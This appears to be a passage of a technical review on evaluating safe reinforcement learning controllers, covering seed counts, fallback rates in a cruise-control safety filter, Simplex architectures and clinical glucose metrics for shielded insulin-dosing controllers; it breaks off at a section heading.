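Using the same seeds for two variants makes their comparison more precise only if seeds that produce good results for one tend to do so for the other. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) runs every variant on the same 50 seeds and averages the 50 differences between matched runs. It then computes a bootstrap interval by drawing 50 of those differences at random, with repeats allowed, recalculating the average, and doing this 50,000 times to see how much the average varies.

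### When enough runs cost too much

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, object that ranking algorithms rigorously often takes too much computation. They ran eight algorithms on 14 small environments, repeating each pairing about 334,000 times to get nearly exact answers. They then drew small samples from these runs and checked how often bootstrap intervals missed the true value. They conclude that researchers should not rely on such intervals in general benchmarks with fewer than 100 seeds, and that finding the best algorithm can take 1,000 or more seeds unless one clearly outperforms the rest.

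Each run in the damaged-robot study took 4 to 14 hours. Running every method with 100 seeds would take 20,000 to 24,000 hours in total, or more than two years if the runs were done one at a time.

As an alternative, Jordan and colleagues propose "scientific testing", which means running small controlled experiments on how a method works. In a gridworld with four rooms, they tested whether different ways of exploring improve a program's behaviour everywhere or only in places it visits often. Starting the program in rarely visited places improved its behaviour across much more of the grid. They would keep benchmarks to check that an idea still works in larger problems, but would draw weaker claims from them.

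An experimenter could save the cheetah's controller when a leg comes off, continue training from that point with and without EWC, and compare safety violations over the next few thousand steps. This would directly test whether EWC preserves safe behaviour, using a small fraction of the computation needed for an eight-million-step run.

But an explanation of how a method works can't replace a measured violation rate, because anyone choosing a controller needs to know how often it will break its limits. For rare failures, even 1,000 seeds may be too few to measure that rate. The figure of 100 seeds comes from a task that required the intervals for all eight algorithms, combined over many environments, to be right at the same time. A single comparison chosen in advance can need far fewer seeds, as the ant results show.

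Faster simulation also makes repeated runs more practical. Tomilin and colleagues completed all their experiments, hundreds of training runs with ten seeds for most results, in two weeks on one graphics processor. They estimate that the same work would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium. Researchers who train on real machines can't speed up their runs this way, so they may have to compare only a few methods and detect only large differences between them.

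Even a study on a tight budget should report the results of individual runs, since publishing them costs nothing extra. For the damaged robots, that would mean five numbers for each combination of method, measure and task. Readers could then average over tasks however they needed, and see whether a single run caused nearly all of experience replay's cost.

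## Fallback use in a safety filter for adaptive cruise control

Readers need the fallback rate to tell whether a low violation count is due to the learned controller or to its safety filter. In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) report in unusual detail how often their simulated car fell back on full braking, why, and how often it was violating its constraint at the time.

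In the tests of adaptive cruise control (ACC) that include these counts, three learned controllers drove the car. Two came from RL on recorded data and one from imitating recorded actions. All three were frozen, meaning that they no longer learned. The constraint is

$$h = g - (3 + 1.5\,v) \ge 0,$$

where $g$ is the gap in metres and $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second. At 15 metres per second the car needs a gap of 25.5 metres, and $h$ is the distance it has to spare. A violation therefore means following too closely, usually long before a collision. An episode counts as safe if $h$ never falls below zero and the car never collides.

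### From a proposed action to full braking

The filter repeats the same procedure every 0.1 seconds:

1. The learned controller proposes an action between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full acceleration).
2. Eight simple models of the car predict the next state. They combine two masses (1,500 and 1,800 kg), two road slopes (0 and 3 degrees) and two actuator strengths (70% and 100%).
3. If every model predicts a spare distance of at least a margin $m$, the action goes through.
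4. Otherwise, a solver looks for the closest action that passes in all eight models.
5. If the solver finds none, or its answer fails a final check, the car brakes fully.

The margin comes from conformal prediction, a way of turning past prediction errors into a bound on the next one. Zhou and colleagues recorded 500 single steps under nominal conditions and measured how far a separate reference model's prediction was from the actual next state. They sorted the errors and took the one at position

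$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 501 \times 0.9 \rceil = 451,$$

which was 0.0919. If the next error comes from the same distribution, it is no larger than this with a probability of at least 90%. Used as a margin on the gap, 0.0919 is about 9 centimetres.

The static version of the filter always uses this margin. The adaptive version recalculates it from the latest 100 steps, never going below 0.0919, and temporarily drops models that have fitted recent movements poorly. A third version, the conformal baseline, uses adaptive conformal inference (ACI), an established method. This version raises the margin after an unexpectedly large error and lowers it slightly after a small one, but always picks a value from the original 500 errors.

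### Results over 180 episodes

Each version drove the same 180 episodes of 50 seconds. These covered three controllers, three conditions (nominal, 20% extra mass, and actuators at 70% strength), and two braking patterns for the car ahead, with ten starting states for each combination.

| Version | Safe episodes | Steps in fallback |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 28 | none |
| Static | 144 | 1.32% |
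| Aligned (static, with changes that the theory requires) | 149 | 1.36% |
| Adaptive | 161 | 1.38% |
| Robust barrier filter | 170 | 0.89% |

The adaptive version's share of safe episodes was 9.4 percentage points higher than the static version's (95% interval 4.4 to 15.6). The ACI baseline had 143 safe episodes, which put its share 0.6 points below the static version's (0.0 to 1.7) and 10 points below the adaptive version's (6.1 to 14.4). The intervals come from resampling the starting states, keeping all three controllers' results for each state together. Each controller was trained with a single seed, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

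The gain came from changing the margin. That change alone also gave 161 safe episodes, while dropping poorly fitting models gave 144, no better than the static version. ACI probably gained nothing because its margin could never exceed the largest of the 500 original errors, and much larger errors occurred when the car ahead braked.

It is less clear that the margin has to adapt. In a later test, Zhou and colleagues chose the best of eight fixed margins on separate episodes. That margin kept 162 of 180 new episodes safe, compared with 158 for the adaptive margin, and the interval for the difference included zero. In another test, with 720 episodes, the adaptive margin beat a fixed margin of 0.25 by 3.8 points when both intervened about equally often. Zhou and colleagues conclude that their evidence does not establish a general advantage for the adaptive margin.

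### Why the calibrated margin is no guarantee

The calibration supports only a claim about the error on a single step. If $\epsilon$ is the largest difference in the probability of any event between the calibration data and actual driving, that error stays within 0.0919 with probability at least $0.9 - \epsilon$. Zhou and colleagues did not estimate $\epsilon$.

This supports a claim about the gap only if the filter applies the margin to the same model whose errors were used to calibrate that margin. The margin must also be larger, because $h$ weights an error in the car's speed by 1.5. A prediction error of size $q$ can change $h$ by up to $\sqrt{1 + 1.5^2}\,q \approx 1.80\,q$, which gives a margin of 0.166. The aligned version met both conditions on all 90,000 steps, but 31 of its 180 episodes were still unsafe.

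One reason is that a 90% chance of staying within the bound at each step gives little assurance over a whole episode. If errors were independent and exceeded the bound 10% of the time, the chance that none exceeded it in 500 steps would be $0.9^{500}$, or about $10^{-23}$. In practice, the large errors came mostly when the car ahead changed speed. The reference model treats that car's speed as constant, but braking at 4 m/s² changes it by 0.4 m/s in one step. The largest error in an episode was typically just above 0.40, more than four times the calibrated value.

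The other reason is that the argument requires the car's final action to satisfy the reference model's constraint, even when that action is the fallback, emergency braking. On 812 steps, full braking failed at least one of the filter's constraints. The results therefore measure how the filter performed in these simulations, and Zhou and colleagues describe them that way. Their data do fit the conditional part of the theory, since no violation occurred on a step where the prediction error was within the calibrated value and the action satisfied the reference model's constraint.

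### When full braking comes too late

The aligned version fell back on 1,224 of 90,000 steps. On 812 of these, no action satisfied all the constraints, and on 439 of the 812 the car was also too close to the car ahead. The adaptive version fell back on 1,241 steps, almost the same rate, but had only 276 violations during fallback. Reporting only the fallback rate would have hidden this difference.

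Full braking can fail because the filter looks only one step ahead. Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second behind one travelling at a steady 7.5. Its actuators are at 70% strength, so full braking slows it by about 3 m/s². It has 0.95 metres to spare beyond the required gap. Holding its speed for one more step would leave 0.20 metres, which is above the margin, so the filter allows it. On the next step, even full braking takes the spare distance to about −0.10 metres. The required gap shrinks as the car slows down, but at first the actual gap shrinks faster. The car loses about 1.5 metres of spare distance before this reverses, which leaves it about 1.3 metres short of the required gap.

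The car became unable to avoid a violation before one occurred, like Hobbs and colleagues' car speeding towards a wall. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup controller can keep the system safe from then on. The cruise-control car left the recoverable states while the filter was still accepting its actions.

The robust barrier filter starts braking earlier. In each of the eight models, it lets the spare distance shrink by at most 20% per step. In the example, a car that holds its speed loses 0.75 metres per step, so the filter intervenes once the car has less than 3.75 metres to spare, well above the 1.5 metres that braking will use. The earlier braking probably explains why the barrier filter had more safe episodes and fewer fallback steps.

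Another approach is to check the fallback itself during operation. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems that repeatedly simulate the backup controller's path and can return to the latest path that was safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that such runtime checks can replace an advance proof that the backup is safe.

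The choice of fallback can matter as much as its timing. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares several fallbacks under the same trigger settings. Without a filter, the hazard rate was 0.269. Retreating lowered it by about 0.20 under all three triggers. Searching for a safe action among random samples led to hazard rates 0.148 to 0.328 higher than retreating did, and under one trigger the rate was higher than with no filter. A study therefore has to describe its fallback and report how often it was feasible.

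### Measuring how the fallback is used

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Fallback rate | share of steps with the fallback in charge |
| Activations | number of separate periods in fallback, and their lengths in seconds |
| Correction size | difference between the proposed and the applied action on corrected steps |
| Unnecessary activations | fallbacks that began although the learned controller would have stayed safe |
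| Missed activations | violations that began with the learned controller in charge |
| Violations during fallback | violation steps with the fallback in charge |
| Performance lost | drop in task performance compared with the same controller without the filter |
| Time to return control | time from the state becoming safe again until the learned controller takes over |

In the aligned version, 140 of the 180 episodes had at least one fallback step. Those episodes averaged 8.7 fallback steps each, which could be one activation of 0.9 seconds or nine separate brief brake applications, and passengers would notice the difference. In Fisac and colleagues' first flight, control switched back and forth rapidly near the edge of the safe region. This also slowed the learning, because the learning algorithm seldom received data on the results of its own commands.

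Averaging over all steps makes corrections look small. In a larger comparison of 2,400 episodes, the adaptive filter's average correction over all steps was 0.0183, or about 90 newtons. But the filter adjusted the learned controller's action on only 6.6% of steps and fell back on about 1%. The average correction on those steps was therefore roughly 1,200 newtons if the 6.6% excludes the fallback steps, or 1,400 newtons if it includes them.

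Latching, which delays or prevents the return of control to the learned controller, can greatly raise the fallback rate. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the original Simplex design the backup controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over, so an activation at step 100 of a 500-step episode gives a fallback rate of 80%. The paper's own design lets the learned controller return. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) proposes a minimum dwell time before that return to prevent oscillation between controllers. The cruise-control filter decides anew at every step which controller to use. If each activation had to last at least two seconds, and no episode ended during that time, the 140 affected episodes would contain at least 2,800 fallback steps, and the rate would be at least 3.1% instead of 1.36%.

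Unnecessary activations of a fallback resemble false alarms, and missed activations resemble missed alarms. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tests a monitor that predicts collisions of a small simulated race car. It reports recall (the share of violations that the monitor predicted), precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and timeliness (how many steps ahead the alarm came). With five of the car's 21 laser measurements missing, simple prediction had a recall of 0.48 and a precision of 1.00. The full method raised recall to 0.94 and warning time from 2.9 to 4.8 steps, but precision fell to 0.76.

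These figures can be calculated because the monitor only raises an alarm, so experimenters can see whether the car then crashes. Once a fallback takes over, they can't see what the learned controller would have done. In a simulator, they can restore the state just before the fallback activated and continue without it, but this doesn't always work. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026), which tests a filter for robot arms, reports that exact restoration failed on two benchmarks.

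In the cruise-control results, 412 of the aligned version's 1,224 fallback steps were unnecessary because a permitted action existed but the solver failed to find it. A better solver would have avoided about a third of the fallbacks, probably with gentler braking in most cases. None of these steps had a violation, but the simulation doesn't include a car behind. On a real road, sudden unnecessary braking could cause a rear-end collision.

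Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, allow for such harm, because they compare what happens with and without the monitor instead of counting correct alarms. If $S$ is a safety score and $M$ a score for the task, both averaged over the test cases, their three measures are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{safety gain} &= S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}},\\
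\text{residual hazard} &= S_{\text{perfect}} - S_{\text{with}},\\
\text{availability cost} &= M_{\text{without}} - M_{\text{with}}.
\end{aligned}$$

"Perfect" means the same system with a component that makes no errors. If $S$ is the share of safe episodes, the adaptive cruise-control filter has a safety gain of 74 percentage points over no filter. Its residual hazard is 11 percentage points, assuming a perfect controller could have kept every episode safe. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) later uses the same measures for a driving monitor.

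The loss of availability is harder to measure, because without a filter the cars crashed in 82 of the 180 episodes, which ended those episodes early. Comparing average comfort or speed would therefore set complete drives against drives cut short by a crash. A report can instead compare performance only up to the moment of the crash, or count the episodes that were both safe and successful. In one set of tasks in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, the filter lowered the success rate from 88% to 83% but raised the share of episodes that were both safe and successful by 19.5 percentage points.

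### Equal violation rates with different fallback rates

Suppose two systems each violate their constraints on 0.1% of steps, and never during fallback. System A is in fallback 2% of the time and System B 40%. If $v$ is the overall violation rate, $f$ the fallback rate and $v_f$ the violation rate during fallback, the learned controller's rate on the steps it controls is

$$v_{\text{learned}} = \frac{v - f\,v_f}{1 - f}.$$

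| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall violation rate | 0.100% | 0.100% |
| Fallback rate | 2% | 40% |
| Violation rate of the learned controller | 0.102% | 0.167% |

By this measure, the two systems are equally safe for a passenger. But B's learned controller commits 63% more violations per step in control, and anyone who wanted to use it with a different fallback would need to know that.

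Even the last row isn't a fair comparison, because the two learned controllers face different states. B's fallback may take over in all heavy traffic and leave only easy driving to the learned controller. In that case, B's learned controller is probably even worse than its figures indicate. But B's fallback might also hand back control when the car is slow and badly placed, and the learned controller could hardly avoid some of the violations then attributed to it.

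*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for robots that learn to walk with the help of a recovery controller. It defines two rates: how often the robot is outside its safe region when both controllers share the work, and how often it would be outside if the learned controller worked alone. Only the first can be observed during training. To compare A and B fairly, experimenters would have to start both learned controllers from the same recorded states in a simulator, without a fallback, and count violations over the same period.

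*SafeExplorer* also shows that a fallback can introduce safety risks. On a simulated four-legged robot, 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall. The robot fell an average of 866 times while learning to walk, after 17,723 falls during the recovery controller's training. A study that trains its fallback should report the failures from that training separately.

### The safety–performance curve

A designer can usually make a filter safer by making it more cautious. A fair comparison therefore varies each filter's caution and plots safety against drawbacks such as lost speed, discomfort or time in fallback. One method is clearly better than another if it is safer at the same level of these drawbacks. The larger cruise-control comparison gives several points for such a plot. Its comfort measure is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

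| Filter | Safe episodes | Steps corrected | Steps in fallback | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier, one model | 74.4% | 8.11% | 0.60% | 2.64 |
| Static | 88.9% | 6.51% | 0.91% | 3.13 |
| Adaptive | 94.3% | 6.63% | 0.95% | 3.24 |
| Fixed margin of 0.45 | 95.3% | 6.77% | 0.97% | 3.36 |
| Robust barrier, eight models | 99.0% | 8.02% | 0.73% | 3.03 |

From the static filter to the fixed margin of 0.45, safety, fallback and jerk all rise together, as expected along a single curve. The robust barrier filter, however, is safer than all three and has less jerk and fewer fallback steps, although it corrects the learned controller more often. Ranking the filters only by how rarely they intervene would put it near the bottom.

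The filter with the lowest fallback rate is also the least safe of the five. It uses only one model of the car, so it can miss dangers that another model would reveal. A low fallback rate can therefore mean either that the learned controller drives well or that the filter fails to detect bad driving.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to make the filter with the 0.45 margin smoother by penalising abrupt changes in its actions. The strongest penalty cut jerk by 70%, but it also reduced safe episodes from 320 to 296 out of 360 and more than doubled the error in following distance. None of the three penalties met their requirements for safety, comfort and tracking.

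### Trigger rates in other studies

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting trigger rates and failure cases, because these can show that a system is operating outside the conditions where its guarantees are reliable. In its experiments, robots moved among obstacles, and gravity, friction, mass and other properties varied between episodes. The shield triggered on 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the robot and task.

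These rates can't be compared with the cruise-control filter's 1% fallback rate. In Kwon and colleagues' study, a trigger means only that the robot was close enough to a hazard for the shield to examine possible actions in detail. If none of them looks safe, the shield picks the one with the best safety score instead of handing over to a separate fallback controller. A study should report separately how often its filter ran a detailed check, changed an action and handed over to a fallback. Tomashevskiy's CPSS study gave no measured rate for any of these.

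In Simplex systems, the fallback rate also depends on how much the designers have proved. Jäger and colleagues point out that the learned controller may operate only where engineers have certified that the backup can recover. If the proof covers only half of the states from which recovery is possible, the backup will take over more often than it would under a complete proof, even with the same two controllers.

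### Frequent fallback under a severe shift

One objection to publishing fallback rates is that readers will treat a high rate as a failure when it may be what the conditions require. Fisac and colleagues' fan experiment supports this objection. Ranking the two versions of the aircraft by how little they overrode the learned controller would have favored the version that did not check its model online and repeatedly hit the ground.

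A severe shift doesn't by itself justify a fallback. When Lin and colleagues changed the mass of the pole in a cart-and-pole simulation, the system moved differently than it had in training, but their learned controller still coped on average. A fallback that took over whenever conditions looked unfamiliar would often have been unnecessary there. To find out whether frequent fallback was justified, experimenters have to run the learned controller without it from the same states and under the same shift. Frequent fallback was justified if the learned controller violates its constraints and the fallback doesn't.

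The safe aircraft, however, stopped following the low part of its planned path. If the fan had run for the rest of its working life, the system would have stayed safe without doing its whole job. A high fallback rate may therefore be good evidence for the filter but poor evidence for the learned controller.

Papers should also report the rate over time and for each condition. In Fisac and colleagues' first flight, the aircraft began with an untrained controller and dropped towards the floor, and the safety controller intervened continually. After about a minute, it intervened only during steep descents. An average over the whole flight would hide this change. After a shift in conditions, a rate that rises and then falls suggests that the learned controller is adapting or that conditions have eased, while a rate that stays high means that the fallback has become the normal controller.

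## Insulin dosing and its agreed clinical measures

Diabetes researchers have largely agreed on how to measure glucose control, so readers can compare results from different trials in the same units, which is rarely possible with studies on simulated cars and robots. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every one to five minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. Most commercial systems are "hybrid" closed loops, which adjust the steady background supply (basal insulin) automatically but still need users to announce meals so that the pump can give a larger single dose (a bolus).

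Insulin dosing is hard to control because insulin acts with a delay. Once injected, it keeps lowering glucose for hours and can't be removed. A controller that responds to high glucose with a second dose before the first has taken full effect can push glucose far too low later. Very low glucose can leave people too confused to help themselves. Very high glucose can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and years of high glucose damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Suspending insulin protects against low glucose but causes high glucose if it goes on too long, so the controller has no fallback that stays safe indefinitely.

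The most common summary is time in range, the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

### From one training patient to nine new ones

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested whether controllers that are safe for one patient are also safe for others. Their simulator describes digestion, insulin absorption and glucose use with differential equations. It has 30 virtual patients (ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults), each modeled with Type 1 diabetes, Type 2 with a pump, and Type 2 without a pump. In Type 1 the body makes no insulin, while in Type 2 it makes some but responds poorly to it.

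Every five minutes, the controller can recommend a bolus, a meal or both. Basal insulin stays fixed. The simulated patient doesn't always follow the recommendations. For example, it refuses a bolus when the sensor reads below 70 and waits at least an hour between boluses. The controller receives 14 numbers, including the sensor reading, the bolus insulin still active, and the time and size of the next scheduled meal. It can't observe the patient's insulin sensitivity or absorption rates.

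Kwon and colleagues trained eight safe RL methods with three seeds each. They trained each controller on a single patient of one age group and diabetes type, because real data on individual patients are scarce. They then ran each controller for seven simulated days on the other nine patients of the same group, without further learning.

| Method | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Shield's gain, Type 1 | Shield's gain, Type 2 with pump | Shield's gain, Type 2 without pump |
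|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |

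PCPO never learned the task. The other seven methods lost between 8.4 and 12.7 percentage points on new patients, or about two and a half hours a day on average. They also got worse on a risk index that scores each glucose value $G$ as

$$r = 10\,f(G)^2, \qquad f(G) = 1.509\,\big((\ln G)^{1.084} - 5.381\big).$$

The index is 0 at a glucose of about 112 mg/dL, about 7.7 at both 70 and 180, and about 18 at 54. Kwon and colleagues give an index below 5 and a time in range above 80% as examples of safety requirements. All seven methods met both requirements on the training patient and neither on new patients, where each method's average index rose from below 5 to above 5.

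During training, however, the constraint was a limit of 100 on a specially designed cost per simulated day. The comparison uses clinical measures, which makes the results easier for doctors to interpret but doesn't show how far the controllers exceeded that limit.

Part of the gap may also come from the choice of training patient. If the first patient in each group is easy to control, even a perfect controller would do worse on the others. Training a separate controller on each test patient would show how much of the loss comes from testing on unfamiliar patients. Training on several patients at once might shrink the gap.

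A new patient is, in the gridworld study's taxonomy, a change in transition dynamics between training and use. The tests were also longer than the one-day training episodes, and in another experiment patients ignored a quarter or half of the recommendations. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate their shield's forecasts. They also call for tests with noise and rare events, and for validation on real patient data. Testing unannounced meals would be particularly useful because these controllers always know when the next scheduled meal is due.

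### What the shield changed

The shield uses a learned model to predict glucose after each candidate action, and makes an action much less likely if the predicted level falls outside the shield's safe limits. If glucose is already below 60, the shield blocks insulin and calls for a small rescue meal. It intervened on 28% to 34% of decisions for every method except PCPO, where it intervened on 17%.

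The shield raised time in range in 22 of the 24 combinations of method and diabetes type, but the gains varied widely. The abstract's gains of 13 to 14 points for PPO-Lag and CPO apply only to Type 2 patients with a pump. In the other two groups, these methods gained 4.5 to 8.1 points. For Type 1, the paper reports an average gain of 6.08 points, but the eight changes in its table average 4.5. The published average seems to leave out CUP and PCPO, which did slightly worse with the shield.

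The paper's tables are also inconsistent about results without the shield. PPO-Lag's time in range on new patients is 75.2% in one table, but the figures for the three diabetes types in other tables average 77.9%, so differences of one or two points mean little. In the experiment with uncooperative patients, the shield's gain for PPO-Lag was 5.6 points with full cooperation, 5.3 when patients accepted 75% of recommendations and 5.0 when they accepted half.

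The shield penalises actions whose forecast glucose falls below 80 mg/dL. This safety margin is meant to keep glucose above 70 even if the forecast is up to 10 mg/dL too high. Kwon and colleagues justify the 10 as roughly twice the model's typical error of 4.4. But their breakdown by patient group shows average errors between 8 and 30 mg/dL. The average error is larger than the margin in five of the nine groups, and largest for children with Type 1 diabetes. For these five groups, readers can't assume that the proven safety bound holds with high probability.

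Kwon and colleagues trained the model on 15 days of simulated records per age group but don't clearly state which patients the records came from. If the test patients were among them, the shield had information about those patients that the controllers lacked.

They also tried a simpler shield with fixed rules, similar to the low-glucose cut-off in commercial pumps. The results for CPO on Type 1 patients show that the choice between the two shields depends on the measure.

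| CPO, Type 1 | Time in range | Risk index | Low events | High events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 81.7% | 4.8 | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| Fixed rules | 82.7% | 6.0 | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| Predictive shield | 86.9% | 3.2 | 5.5% | 0.2% |

The predictive shield had the best time in range and risk index, but the fixed rules led to far fewer lows. A doctor treating someone who has lost consciousness from low glucose in the past might prefer the fixed rules.

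The paper doesn't give the denominator for its event percentages. They can't be shares of time, because the first row would then add up to only 94.5%. Readers can therefore compare the study's time in range with other research, but not its figures for low blood sugar, which is the more urgent danger.

### What the consensus asks trials to report

The agreed measures of low glucose are time below 70 mg/dL and time below 54 mg/dL. *Continuous glucose monitoring and metrics for clinical trials* (Battelino, Alexander and colleagues, 2022), an international consensus statement endorsed by eight diabetes organisations, lists both among its core measures.

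| Core measure | Target for most adults |
|---|---|
| Time from 70 to 180 mg/dL | above 70% |
| Time below 70 | under 4%, about an hour a day |
| Time below 54 | under 1%, about 15 minutes a day |
| Time above 180 | under 25% |
| Time above 250 | under 5% |
| Coefficient of variation | at most 36% (Type 1) |

The list also includes average glucose and its standard deviation. For people over 60 or at high risk, the targets are looser for time in range (above 50%) and stricter for time below 70 (under 1%).

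A valid assessment of glucose control needs 14 consecutive days of sensor data with at least 70% of readings present. For a sensor that takes a reading every five minutes, that is at least 2,823 of 4,032 possible readings. Trials should use one brand and model of sensor throughout, name it, and report day and night results separately. A low-glucose episode counts as an event only if it lasts at least 15 minutes, and it ends when glucose has stayed above the threshold for 15 minutes. Without these rules, a single dip that hovers around 70 mg/dL could be counted as one event or several.

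The number of lows recorded also depends on how often glucose is measured. Battelino and colleagues cite a trial in which sensors detected three to six times as many lows as finger-prick tests did over the same period. But a sensor can't identify severe hypoglycaemia, which doctors define by the need for another person's help, so researchers have to record it separately.

The consensus also defines a meaningful difference in time in range as at least 5 percentage points for one person, or 3 points between the averages of two treatment groups. By that standard, the testbed's loss of about 10 points on new patients is large, while the shield's gain of 0.7 points for TRPO-Lag is negligible. The testbed falls short of the consensus because its tests last seven days instead of 14 and it doesn't report time below 70 or 54. Both problems would be easy to fix, since the simulator already calculates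 glucose at every step.

The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, can rise even when both of those measures improve. If someone's average glucose falls from 180 to 150 and its standard deviation falls from 60 to 54, the coefficient rises from 33% to 36%. Battelino and colleagues list this as a limitation but keep the measure, partly because people above 36% have a higher risk of low glucose.

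### What time in range leaves out

Time in range does not distinguish a reading of 65 from one of 40, or lows from highs. Two people can each spend 75% of their time in range while one spends 1% of the time below 70 and the other spends 10%, or almost two and a half hours a day. Similarly, in the testbed, the fixed-rule shield replaced most of CPO's lows with highs but raised its time in range by only one percentage point.

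In their consensus, Battelino and colleagues address this by asking that trials report both measures of lows alongside time in range. They also suggest combined endpoints, such as the share of participants who spend more than 70% of the time in range and less than 1% below 54 mg/dL. This works well as long as authors and readers use all the measures, but abstracts and rankings often use only one, usually time in range.

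A second criticism, which is harder to answer, is that the evidence linking more time in range to fewer complications is retrospective. Battelino and colleagues acknowledge that no long-term randomised trial has confirmed the link. The established alternative is HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months and predicts complications well. But as *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes* points out, HbA1c can't show how often or how severely glucose fell too low. Time in range and time below range are more informative for comparing dosing controllers over a few weeks, even if their link to blindness or kidney failure decades later is less certain.

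### How long the algorithm was in charge

If an automated insulin system loses its sensor signal or the user switches automation off, the pump typically follows a preset programme instead. Time in automated mode is the share of time when the algorithm controls dosing, so it is roughly the opposite of a fallback rate.

The consensus list of endpoints does not include how often the algorithm chose the dose, so a trial can follow the list completely without disclosing it. Many studies report the figure anyway, but they calculate it in different ways.

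*Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* reports that automation ran for a median of 80.6% of all time, with the sensor in use 90.9% of the time. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump*, a trial in adults, reports that automation ran 90.2% of the time and sensor readings were available 91.6% of the time. Automation needs sensor readings, so in the adult trial it ran almost whenever it could. In the children's study, the sensor was in use but automation was off for roughly a tenth of the time. This difference is visible only because both studies also reported sensor use.

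Other figures for time in automated mode are calculated differently. Participants in *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks* used automation on 87% of nights, for a median of nine hours, so it ran for only about a third of all hours. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* counts the share of the pump's five-minute basal doses that the algorithm decided, so its calculation may exclude time when the pump was disconnected. A small hospital trial, *Automated Insulin Delivery with Remote Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Hospitalized Patients*, made time in automated mode a primary endpoint and reported a median of 95%.

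The Control-IQ study bases its glucose results on all readings, whichever mode the pump was in. That is the right main result for patients, who also live with the interruptions, but it doesn't show how well the algorithm itself doses. The difference can matter after a single serious event. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in 26 adults on dialysis in which one person had severe hypoglycemia during the automated period, while the algorithm was not running. The event belongs in the system's record. Whether it also counts against the algorithm depends on when the algorithm stopped, because insulin it gave an hour earlier would still have been working.

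A trial should therefore report time in automated mode as a share of all hours, with the causes and lengths of interruptions. The overnight study lists the causes and how often they occurred. A trial should also report glucose results overall and for each mode, and state which mode was active at each severe event and how long it had been active. However, as with fallback in a car, the two modes may operate in situations of different difficulty.

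### What pooling makes possible

Shared measures let researchers combine different teams' trials of different systems. Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues (2025), in *Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems*, pooled 37 randomised trials in which 2,228 people with Type 1 diabetes used one of seven systems. In trials with a mean participant age of 18 or over, time in range averaged 70.8% (95% interval 68.6 to 73.0) and time below 70 averaged 2.0% (1.8 to 2.2).

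A single trial's result can also be far from the pooled average. Di Molfetta and colleagues estimate that a new trial in adults would probably find an average time in range between 59.5% and 82.0%. That interval is five times as wide as the one for the overall average. Some of the variation comes from participants' glucose control before the trial. Trials whose participants started with an HbA1c below 7.7% averaged 72.3% time in range, compared with 64.9% for the others.

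The next table gives average time in range for each system, first as measured and then adjusted to a starting HbA1c of 7.5%.

| System | Under 18 | Under 18, adjusted | Adults | Adults, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamAPS FX | 66.5% | 70.2% | 72.4% | 73.0% |
| Control-IQ | 68.0% | 68.5% | 71.8% | 70.5% |
| DBLG1 | 66.2% | 65.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| iLet | 60.0% | 61.8% | 69.0% | 69.4% |
| MiniMed 670G | 63.9% | 65.8% | 69.3% | 70.2% |
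| MiniMed 780G | 59.3% | 65.5% | 74.4% | 76.4% |
| Omnipod 5 | no trials | no trials | 63.1% | 66.1% |

The MiniMed 780G ranks first among adults and last among younger people. Two of its three trials in the younger group enrolled people with a starting HbA1c above 9.5%, and after adjustment it moves to fourth of six. Adjustment also moves Control-IQ from first to second in that group, behind CamAPS FX, but their intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be due to chance.

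### Why the same units still don't give a ranking

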